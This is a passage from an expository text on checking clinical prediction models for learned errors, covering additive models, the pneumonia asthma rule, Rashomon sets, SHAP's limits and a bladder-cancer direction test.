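4. It recalculates the residuals and moves on to the next feature, cycling through all of them for up to 5,000 rounds. It stops early if 50 rounds in a row bring no improvement on a separate validation set.
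5. It adds together all the trees that used the same feature, and the sum is that feature's curve.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients died. Everyone starts with a predicted risk of 10%, so the residual is +0.9 for each patient who died and −0.1 for each survivor. If 70 of the 400 patients over age 70 died, their average residual is +0.075. The other 30 deaths were among the 600 younger patients, whose average residual is −0.05. A tree that splits at age 70 will therefore raise the older group's scores slightly and lower the younger group's. Thousands of these small corrections, with splits at different ages, produce the final curve. The software then adds any pair terms, choosing the pairs that best explain the remaining error.

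The same predictions can come from different curves. If someone adds 1 to every point on the age curve and subtracts 1 from the baseline, no patient's total changes. The software removes this ambiguity by centring each curve, shifting it so that its average over the training patients is zero and moving the difference into the baseline. After centring, a value above zero raises a patient's risk compared with the average for that feature, and a value below zero lowers it.

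Caruana and colleagues also used bagging. They trained 100 versions of the pneumonia model on random resamples of the patients and averaged them. To show how much the versions varied, they drew what they call pseudo-error bars, one standard deviation above and below each curve. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, agree that the usual bars have only a heuristic justification. They changed the fitting method to average successive trees instead of summing them, which let them derive proper confidence intervals for each curve.

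Both kinds of error bar show how much the curve might change if someone collected another sample of similar patients. A curve with tight error bars can still be dangerous to use, because the bars don't measure whether the pattern would hold if doctors treated those patients differently.

### Expectations before curves

A curve is easy to explain after seeing it. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67, jumps again at 86 and drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, and that the drop may occur because people who live past 100 are unusually hardy. They also consider that the second jump and the drop may be artefacts. A reader who can draw on so many kinds of explanation would rarely find a curve that contradicts medical knowledge.

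A safer procedure starts before anyone opens the graphs.

1. A clinician writes down the expected direction for each feature, such as "asthma raises the risk of death", and leaves a blank where medicine gives no clear expectation.
2. The clinician looks at each curve next to a histogram of the training patients, to see which parts of the curve have enough patients behind them.
3. The clinician marks each place where the curve contradicts the expectation by more than the error bars.
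4. For each conflict, the clinician writes down which patients will get a wrong prediction, and in what circumstances.

The fourth step produces the error forecast, and the second often explains the conflict. Hsiao and colleagues found that their earthquake model predicted a lower chance of sliding where groundwater was less than 0.7 metres deep. Physically, shallow groundwater should raise the chance, because it saturates more of the soil. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, prevented sliding at the other 19. If so, the model will underestimate the danger at shallow-groundwater sites with weaker soil.

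### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, the network's advantage in AUC was about 0.02.

The researchers also tried a method that learned readable rules, and one of the rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to predict risk before the decision to admit. Without hospital care, patients with asthma are at much higher risk, so a model that rated them as safe could lead doctors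 to send them home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthma patients, but they had no way to know what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

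Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets. It had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. GA2M reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the additive model without pairs, 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many large trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term appeared again, with a negative score.

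The paper plots this term in a small graph but doesn't print its value, so the asthma weights in the following example are invented. The baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and the +0.35 for age is the real curve's value at age 86. In the example, every other feature contributes zero, and the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more.

| Asthma weight | Total score | Predicted risk of death | Decision |
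|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned | −2.2 + 0.35 − 0.4 = −2.25 | 9.5% | Sent home |
| 0, term removed | −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85 | 13.6% | Admitted |
| +0.4, term reversed | −2.2 + 0.35 + 0.4 = −1.45 | 19.0% | Admitted |

One can also calculate which patients the hospital would wrongly send home. If +0.4 is the right weight, the learned weight makes every asthma patient's score 0.8 too low. The hospital would then wrongly send home all the asthma patients whose predicted risk is between about 4.8% and 10%, because their corrected risk is between 10% and about 20%. With either weight, asthma patients below that range would go home and those above it would be admitted. The error doesn't affect patients without asthma.

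This is the clearest case of predicting an error by inspecting a model. The prediction specifies a learned relationship, the group it will harm and the decision that will lead to the harm. As with the ink rule, the held-out test can't reveal the problem, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care.

The forecast concerns the direction of the model's error more than its size. The data contain few, if any, patients with asthma who went without the extra care, so they can't show whether the right weight is +0.4 or +1.5. No one has tested the forecast on patients. A test would require using the unrepaired model to send people with asthma home.

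The model's advantage over studying the data directly is also smaller here than it looks, because a table of deaths by asthma status would probably have made a doctor just as suspicious.

Similar patterns appear in other hospital data. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, reports that 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of patients without asthma. Fast admission to intensive care can't be the whole explanation, because these patients were all already critically ill. Perhaps doctors move people with asthma into intensive care while they are less sick, but the death rates alone don't establish that.

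### Other traces of hospital routine

Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem, so finding it again mainly showed that GA2M makes a known problem visible. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are better evidence that reading the model can reveal something new. Both lowered the predicted risk, and the 1990s project had noticed neither. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma, since these patients may seek care earlier and receive more aggressive treatment. They recommend investigating before changing the terms, so the predicted errors are plausible but not yet confirmed.

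Other curves reflect how staff recorded the data. The heart-rate graph has a strange shape because 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, the code for "not measured or assumed normal". No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range for nearly every healthy adult. If another hospital entered real measurements, a patient with a pulse of 75 would fall on a part of the curve that no training patient supports. A reader needs only the graph and the histogram to look up the score the model would give that patient and predict that it will be unreliable.

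Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found a similar trace in data on 24,508 intensive-care patients. The PF ratio measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood, and the predicted risk of death dropped sharply at a ratio of exactly 332. Doctors usually skip this test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Patients whose measured ratio is 332 therefore get a low risk score that reflects healthier patients who weren't tested. A doctor could easily miss this in the raw data, but the drop is obvious on the curve.

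The blood-pressure curve in the same model dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to patients just above a treatment threshold receiving stronger treatment, which lowers their risk. But when they replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones that followed a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. At least some of the pattern may come from the fitting method.

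In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong. By "wrong" he meant patterns that are true in the data but misleading for the model's intended use. A clinician who checks a model for errors should therefore expect to find several, and be suspicious if they find none.

### Too many curves to read

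A doctor could read the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using data from 195,901 patients and 3,956 features, including lab results, summaries of doctors' notes and past admissions. On 100,823 later patients, its AUC was 0.783, which matched the best black box they tried and beat logistic regression's 0.752. The model had 4,456 terms, so reading every graph would take about 74 hours at one minute each.

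Instead, they showed the six terms that contributed most to the model's prediction for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the top six terms were all drugs from the previous stay, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. An expert can see from these terms that the predicted risk is high because the drugs suggest an aggressive cancer.

The six terms add up to only 1.54 points, though. A score has to rise by about 4.9 points to get from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93%, so more than two-thirds of the increase came from terms that the figure omits. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and say that usually fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient.

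Sorting the terms by importance is a sensible way to explain one prediction but is less suited to finding bad rules. A term that matters only for a rare group can rank near the bottom overall and still decide the prediction for someone in that group. Caruana and colleagues suggest also ranking terms by their largest possible contribution for any single patient, which would move some of these terms to the top.

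Another option is to use fewer features. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) cut each of its models of DNA and RNA sequences down to the ten most important features so that people can inspect the whole model. But problems can be harder to notice in a smaller model. Chang and colleagues compared a standard EBM with a version that used fewer features because it greedily picked the most useful one at each step. When they predicted income from US census data, the sparser version's loss (a measure of how far its probabilities were from the outcomes) was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial group. In data on criminal defendants, the sparser model showed almost no effect of race, but Chang and colleagues warn that such a model may have absorbed racial patterns through correlated features, where a reader is less likely to notice them.

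### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to ten datasets with several methods. The average AUCs of the four best methods were between 0.864 and 0.866, but the curves often disagreed. On the defendants' data, race appeared to hardly matter in the sparser EBM (AUC 0.745) but to matter a great deal in a spline model (AUC 0.743). A reader given only one of these models would make a confident forecast about what happens when the recorded race changes, but the forecast would depend on which model they were given.

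Correlated features are one reason for this. Suppose a hospital takes every patient's temperature at the ear and at the forehead, and in the training data the two readings always agree. One model gives 0.6 points for a fever at the ear and ignores the forehead. Another gives 1.0 for the ear and −0.4 for the forehead. Every patient with a fever gets 0.6 points from both models, so testing them on similar patients can't reveal the difference. A doctor would approve of the first model but object to the second, because in it a fever at the forehead seems to lower the risk. If the ear thermometer later breaks and always shows a normal temperature, the first model gives a feverish patient 0 points and the second gives −0.4.

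Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, state the general problem. If some function *h*ᵢ of one feature is nearly equal to a sum of functions *h*ⱼ of the others, then for any number Δ,

Σ *f*(*x*) ≈ [*f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Δ*h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)] + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − Δ*h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)].

The model can add any multiple of *h*ᵢ to one curve and subtract it from the others. Statisticians call this concurvity, and centring doesn't remove it. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues created an outcome that depended directly on three features, then replaced one of them with a feature that had helped to generate it. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between training runs, but the second model would lead a reader to a different conclusion about what drove the outcome. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive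 Models Might Be Groups* (2025) gives an extreme example in which two nearly identical features received curves that were almost mirror images.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), however, found closely matching curves when it compared four very different ways of fitting an additive model on one benchmark. It concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished converging, except when features are strongly correlated. A hospital could therefore fit the model in two ways and trust a forecast more if both sets of curves support it. Medical features are often correlated, so the exception will often apply.

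A more thorough check is to look at all the good models together. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model that fits the data about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as

*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ },

where *F* is the family of models under consideration, *L* is the error on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the amount of extra error that still counts as good. If θ is 0.01, the set includes every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

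*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to approximate this set for additive models whose curves have few steps. A user can sample models from the set to see whether a sudden jump appears in most of them or only a few, and can search for a good model that satisfies a monotonic constraint. For the pneumonia data, this could help settle whether to base a forecast on the jump at age 86. If many equally accurate models have no jump there, the data don't require one. But if every good model gave asthma a negative weight, that would confirm the pattern without making it any safer to use.

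### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

The researchers on the 1990s project believed that they were giving up accuracy for safety. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that this trade-off was general, because accurate prediction usually required complex methods. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the trade-off doesn't exist for many problems. In Rudin's view, Breiman compared complex models with ones that were too simple, such as straight-line regressions and poorly optimised trees, and overlooked the readable models in between.

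The argument starts with noise, meaning that patients with identical features can have different outcomes. If one model is wrong on 10% of cases and another on 14%, randomly flipping 20% of the labels raises their measured error rates to 26% and 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. On a test set of 500 cases, the standard error of each rate also grows, from about 1.3 points to 2.0 for the first model. Together, these changes make a difference that was fairly easy to detect hard to distinguish from chance.

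Semenova and colleagues describe four steps that lead from noise to simplicity.

1. Noise in the labels increases the variance of a model's measured error.
2. Higher variance makes models generalise worse, because a flexible model fits the accidents of its training set.
3. Analysts notice the poor results on validation data and switch to a simpler family of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models are about as good as the best one, and with so many to choose from, an even simpler model is likely to be among them.

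They prove parts of this under stated conditions and support the fourth step with experiments on 19 datasets. The argument also requires that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. Noise will not help an additive model if the outcome depends on a strong interaction among five features.

Some medical evidence fits the theory very well. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on survey data from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. The AUCs ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The EBM reached 0.8430, only 0.001 behind the best model, a large pretrained network. The choice of features mattered far more. Including a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack, raised every model's AUC by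 about 0.05.

Rudin's experience suggests that a readable model can end up more accurate than a black box. In Scallan's (2026) interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalled trying to predict failures in New York's power grid from very messy records. Black boxes gave poor suggestions. When the team switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy improved beyond that of the black boxes.

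Other results go against the theory, even for data in tables. On the intensive-care data with the PF ratio, a random forest reached an AUC of 0.860 and the best additive model 0.835. Hsiao and colleagues' earthquake model included every possible pair term but reached 0.88, compared with 0.92 for a black box made of deeper trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, notes that such systematic comparisons are still rare.

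Complex models also lead public leaderboards. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 datasets and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The best linear model scored 919 points and the best method 1,569. Since then, networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables have moved ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks take the top places on a newer collection of 142 datasets.

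Elo depends on how often a method wins, not by how much. A network that beat the EBM by 0.001 on every dataset would have a perfect record against it, even though the difference would be too small to matter to a hospital. Linear models, however, lost by a large margin. On average, the best method on each TabArena dataset had about 31% less error than the best linear entry. This counts against simplicity, but it also supports part of Rudin's case, since Rudin considers linear models too simple for most problems and recommends additive models and optimised trees.

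A hospital can train both kinds of model on its own data to see whether the readable one is less accurate. Even if their average accuracy is the same, the two may make different mistakes. In the heart-attack study, the EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the boosted-tree models but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained networks. Errors predicted from the EBM's curves might therefore not occur in a network with the same AUC.

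Rudin does not extend the argument to images and language. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so there is little noise to hide the advantage of a complex model, and large neural networks perform best. Additive models also suit these inputs poorly. A model of skin photographs would need a curve for every pixel, and the brightness of one pixel is almost useless for judging whether a lesion is malignant.

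Sometimes people can first turn the raw input into readable features. Saveliev and colleagues had language models propose features of genetic sequences that a biologist would understand, such as how often a short pattern occurs. Their compact models were competitive with a neural network trained on the same sequences. This approach depends on finding features that capture what matters, which is much harder for a photograph of a lesion than for a genetic sequence.

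## Checking a model that cannot be read directly

A doctor can read an additive model because each of its small trees uses one feature, so all the trees for age add up to one curve. In gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for tables of data, each tree can check several features in a row. If a tree checks age and then tumour stage, the points for stage depend on the patient's age. After several hundred such trees, no single curve shows how stage affects the prediction.

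People check a model they cannot read directly in two main ways. They can compute a post-hoc explanation and inspect that instead of the model. Or they can query the model by changing an input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. Querying works even when a company keeps its model secret, provided it lets others run it.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction for one patient and its average output among that patient's features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which bases the division on Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together.

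*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. The model gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20, so for a patient with both symptoms, SHAP divides the 60-point difference between fever and cough.

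Suppose we first learn that the patient has a fever. Half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so their average score is 40, and the fever has added 20 points. Learning about the cough then raises the score from 40 to 80. If we learn about the cough first, the cough adds 20 points and the fever adds 40. SHAP averages each symptom's contribution over the two orders.

| Order in which we learn the features | Fever adds | Cough adds |
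|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

If the model is changed so that a cough always adds 10 points, the patient with both symptoms scores 90, the average rises to 25, and the same calculation gives 30 points to fever and 35 to cough. An older method followed only the order of the questions in the tree. Cough comes first in the new tree, so that method would give cough 25 points and fever 40, although cough now matters more.

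With *M* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when we know only those features. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of dividing the prediction into a sum has three properties they consider desirable. One is that the shares add up to the prediction, and another is that a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

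For each feature in an 18-feature model, there are 131,072 possible sets of the other features. Lundberg and colleagues found a faster method for tree models. It can explain one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds, which is partly why SHAP plots so often accompany boosted models.

A SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing the feature, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, the original model gives a patient with a cough but no fever a score of 0, and the score would still be 0 without the cough. SHAP nevertheless assigns +10 to the cough and −30 to the absence of fever, which together account for the drop from the average score of 20. The cough gets credit because it raises the expected score when the patient's fever status is unknown.

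### How much a feature matters and which way it pushes

To get an overview of a model, users commonly average the size of each feature's SHAP values over many patients, ignoring the signs, and plot the averages as a bar chart of feature importance.

Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, and its weight is +0.5. Patients with the condition have a SHAP value of +0.4 and the others have −0.1, so the average absolute value is 0.16. If the weight were −0.5, every sign would flip, but the average absolute value would still be 0.16. A bar showing this average is therefore the same length whether the condition raises the risk or lowers it.

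The average can mislead even as a measure of size. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model that clearly uses a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every possible patient. This can happen because the usual version of SHAP runs the model on mixtures of different patients' features, including combinations that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs there can cancel the real effect. They prove that shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP removes the problem. Strong correlation between features causes a different problem, because equally good models can rank the same features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking method fully avoids this.

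A more detailed chart, the beeswarm plot, keeps the signs of the SHAP values. For each feature, it shows a dot for every patient, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the value of the feature. If the dots for high tumour stage are on the side that lowers risk, an attentive doctor can notice the reversal. But these charts often show only the most important features, and a bladder cancer study from 2026 shows how a reversed feature can be left out.

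### A model that learned the wrong direction

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, October 2026) uses data from a British trial of patients whose bladder cancer had not grown into the muscle. Of the 472 patients enrolled, 435 had enough follow-up to analyse, and the cancer returned in 153 of them. The researchers trained XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, to predict recurrence from 18 features. For seven of these features, published European risk systems give the direction in which risk should rise.

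The researchers then ran what they call a counterfactual direction test.

1. Take the expected direction of each feature from the published risk systems.
2. Choose a patient and a feature, and change the feature to the next-worse value that occurs in the data, such as from tumour stage Ta to the more advanced T1. Leave the other 17 features as they are.
3. Run the model on the original patient and on the altered one. If the predicted risk falls, count a violation.
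4. Repeat for every patient and all seven features, then calculate the share of violations for each feature.
5. Retrain the model on different subsets of the patients and run the test again, to separate violations that keep returning from accidents of one training run. Abbas and colleagues did this 50 times.

The table gives their results for the ordinary model. The last column shows how each feature's values correlate with its signed SHAP values. A positive number means worse values tend to push the prediction up, as they should.

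| Feature made worse | Checks in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall, in percentage points | Correlation with signed SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive tumour) | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 |
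| Rate of past recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 |

The model's AUC was 0.718, close to that of a corrected version. Its probabilities were somewhat too high overall, a common fault that doesn't indicate a reversed feature. Recalibration brought the calibration slope to a perfect 1.00 but left the reversal in place. Testing on held-out groups of hospitals didn't expose the reversal either, because the uncorrected and corrected models both had an AUC of 0.721. The SHAP importance chart looked plausible, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was among the top ten features.

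Abbas and colleagues conclude that SHAP did not reveal the problem. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, because the signed SHAP values for carcinoma in situ, stage and grade are all clearly in the wrong direction. Plotting those values for the seven features, whatever their rank, would have revealed the three worst reversals. The same reversed signs appear in the explanation of a single prediction, but the values are tiny and easy to overlook. For one patient with a high-grade stage Ta tumour, the model predicted a 27.0% risk, and SHAP attributed +0.5 points to the low stage and −0.6 to the high grade.

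The reversal was also in the raw data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with stage Ta tumours but 28.4% of those with T1, so a simple table would have shown it before anyone trained a model. Abbas and colleagues suspect that patients with more advanced tumours received more intensive treatment, much as pneumonia patients with asthma did, but the trial had no measure of treatment that would let them test this.

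The model's errors on the number of tumours are harder to catch with a table. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, as doctors would expect, yet adding a tumour lowered the model's prediction in about a fifth of the checks. This may be less alarming than Abbas and colleagues suggest when they treat it as decisive evidence that the model was doing more than copying a backwards dataset. The test counts a fall of any size, and boosted trees trained on few patients produce many small, accidental steps. A sample-size rule cited in the study requires 1,454 patients for a model with 18 features, more than three times as many as this one had. The model also got the overall direction for the number of tumours right, with a SHAP correlation of +0.84. Still, a fall of 11.9 points would matter to the patient who received that prediction.

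Choosing a readable model would not have prevented the reversal. Logistic regression gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 training runs, grade in 47 and stage in 41. But a doctor could have seen those minus signs in a minute, without SHAP or a special test. Logistic regression's AUC was 0.713, only 0.005 below the boosted model's.

### Refitting the model with the directions fixed

Abbas and colleagues then trained the same kind of model with a monotonic constraint on each of the seven features, so that a worse value could never lower the predicted risk. The direction test found no violations, as the constraint guarantees, and the AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 without the constraint. That difference is well within chance, so the evidence supports no measurable loss better than it supports an improvement.

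The constraint removed most of the influence of the three features whose effects had pointed the wrong way. Out of 18 features, the typical importance rank was 15 for grade, 17 for stage and 18 for carcinoma in situ. The data favoured downward effects, which the constraint ruled out, so the best fit left the effects almost flat. The model recovered its accuracy from other features. Abbas and colleagues consider this correct behaviour, because a protective effect that comes from treatment would not hold in a clinic that treats patients differently.

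That argument implies that if treatment caused the reversal, the ordinary model will underestimate the risk of patients with advanced tumours wherever they receive less intensive care. Like the one for asthma, this forecast concerns a learned relationship and the group it would harm. Nobody has yet tested it at a clinic that provides less intensive care. The earlier test also doesn't show which individual predictions in the trial were wrong. Patients with stage T1 tumours did have fewer recurrences in the trial, so lower predictions for them may often have been right.

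Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed also involves an assumption, because a real patient with a more advanced tumour would probably differ in other ways. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested the TBS, a score for organ transplants that uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. The researchers added cancer to the data of 1,000 simulated patients who didn't have it and checked whether predicted survival moved in the expected direction. For some patients it moved the wrong way, which in effect gives people with cancer lower priority. How often this happened depended on how the researchers assumed the patients' other features would change along with the cancer. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the rate was about 10% under one assumption and over 50% under the other two. Someone who reports a single rate should therefore also report what they held fixed.

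### A limit on what attributions can show

In the bladder cancer study, the signed SHAP values happened to show correctly what the model had learned. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in PNAS), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that no attribution method with two particular properties can be relied on to do this in general.

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.
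- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases near a particular patient's value. The doctor adopts some rule for deciding this from the attributions, such as "a positive value means rising". Let sensitivity be the rate at which the rule is guaranteed to recognise a falling model, and specificity the rate at which it is guaranteed to recognise a rising one. The theorem states that

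specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and always answering "falling" gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination than guesses like these. The theorem applies when the model class includes functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks do, and when the baseline population includes values well away from the patient's.

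A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is a blood test whose values from 0 to 100 are equally common, and the model predicts a 40% risk for a patient with a value of 50. Because there are no other features, the test's SHAP value is this patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

| Model | Predicted risk between 40 and 60 | Average risk elsewhere | Average risk overall | SHAP value at 50 |
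|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 30% to 50% | 27.5% | 30% | +10 points |
| B | Falls from 50% to 30% | 27.5% | 30% | +10 points |
| C | Rises from 30% to 50% | 52.5% | 50% | −10 points |

Models A and B get the same SHAP value although they behave in opposite ways near the patient, and models A and C get opposite values although they are identical there. The average behind each value depends on patients far away, so changing the model's predictions for them can produce any attribution alongside any local behaviour. For models with more features, Bilodeau and colleagues use functions that ignore every feature except one. Linearity and completeness then imply that the ignored features get zero attribution and the remaining feature gets the whole difference, as in the table.

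The theorem limits only worst-case sensitivity and specificity, so SHAP might still work for most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it does. In one very simple family of curves, too small for the theorem to apply, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the patient's own values) did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

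SHAP probably got the directions right for bladder cancer partly because the question was easier. The correlations in the study summarise a feature's direction over all patients, while the theorem concerns the model's behaviour close to one patient. Carcinoma in situ is also a yes-or-no feature, and tumour stage has only a few levels, so there are few or no other values at which the model could behave differently. The theorem assumes a continuous feature, or at least one with more than a few values. Age, which has many values, had a SHAP correlation of +0.34, although making patients older lowered the prediction in 40% of the checks.

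Querying the model avoids the problem. Running models A and B at 50 and again at 55 gives 40% and 45% for one, and 40% and 35% for the other. To guarantee an answer over a whole range of values, one also needs a limit on how fast the output can change, since a model could otherwise have a narrow spike between the values that someone happened to try. If *L* is that limit, Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* random queries will detect a change of more than ε within a distance δ with probability at least

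1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

and that they never give a false alarm when the feature has no effect there. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, however, and for ten features the paper's estimate is about 20,000 queries. The bladder cancer test was cheap because it changed one feature at a time and moved only between values that occur in the data, so two runs of the model settled each check.

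### When an explanation does carry information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument and identifies an exception. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that the prediction alone allows. By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the user sees them for any finite number of patients. A deep enough tree can use tiny regions to match any set of predictions for other patients and still produce the SHAP values the user saw.

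SHAP becomes informative if the tree has a limited depth and the user knows the limit. A tree with a depth of at most three has at most eight different outputs, so once a few of them are known, the rest of the tree can't vary much. Limiting depth helps less with a boosted model, because the model still adds together hundreds of trees.

An explanation meets this strict standard only if it rules something out with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations that fail it can still help people explore data or find bugs. This suggests that someone checking a medical model could use SHAP to find suspicious relationships and then query the model to confirm them.

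### Flaws that nobody has thought of

A direction test can only check directions that someone has named in advance. A doctor reading an additive model's graphs can also notice an effect that probably no one would have thought to test for, such as a sudden drop in risk at a PF ratio of exactly 332. In the bladder cancer model, eleven of the 18 features had no listed direction, so the test could not check them, even though the corrected model relied on them to make up for the features it had stopped using.

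An earlier experiment with images had shown that finding a model's flaws depends heavily on knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a false cue to one category. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that the networks relied on the cue by adding it to other images and watching the answer change. They then compared explanations from these networks with explanations from normal ones.

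When the researchers knew the cue and tested the methods on images that contained it, heat maps of the important pixels picked out the tag and the stripes, but the methods struggled with the blur. When the images lacked the cue, as they would for someone who didn't know to include it, the explanations gave no clear sign of a problem. The heat maps also caused false alarms by highlighting the tag in networks that didn't use it.

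The study then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants not warned about false cues, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only one method, TCAV, led people to reject it. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept the user supplies, so it too depends on someone naming the right concept.

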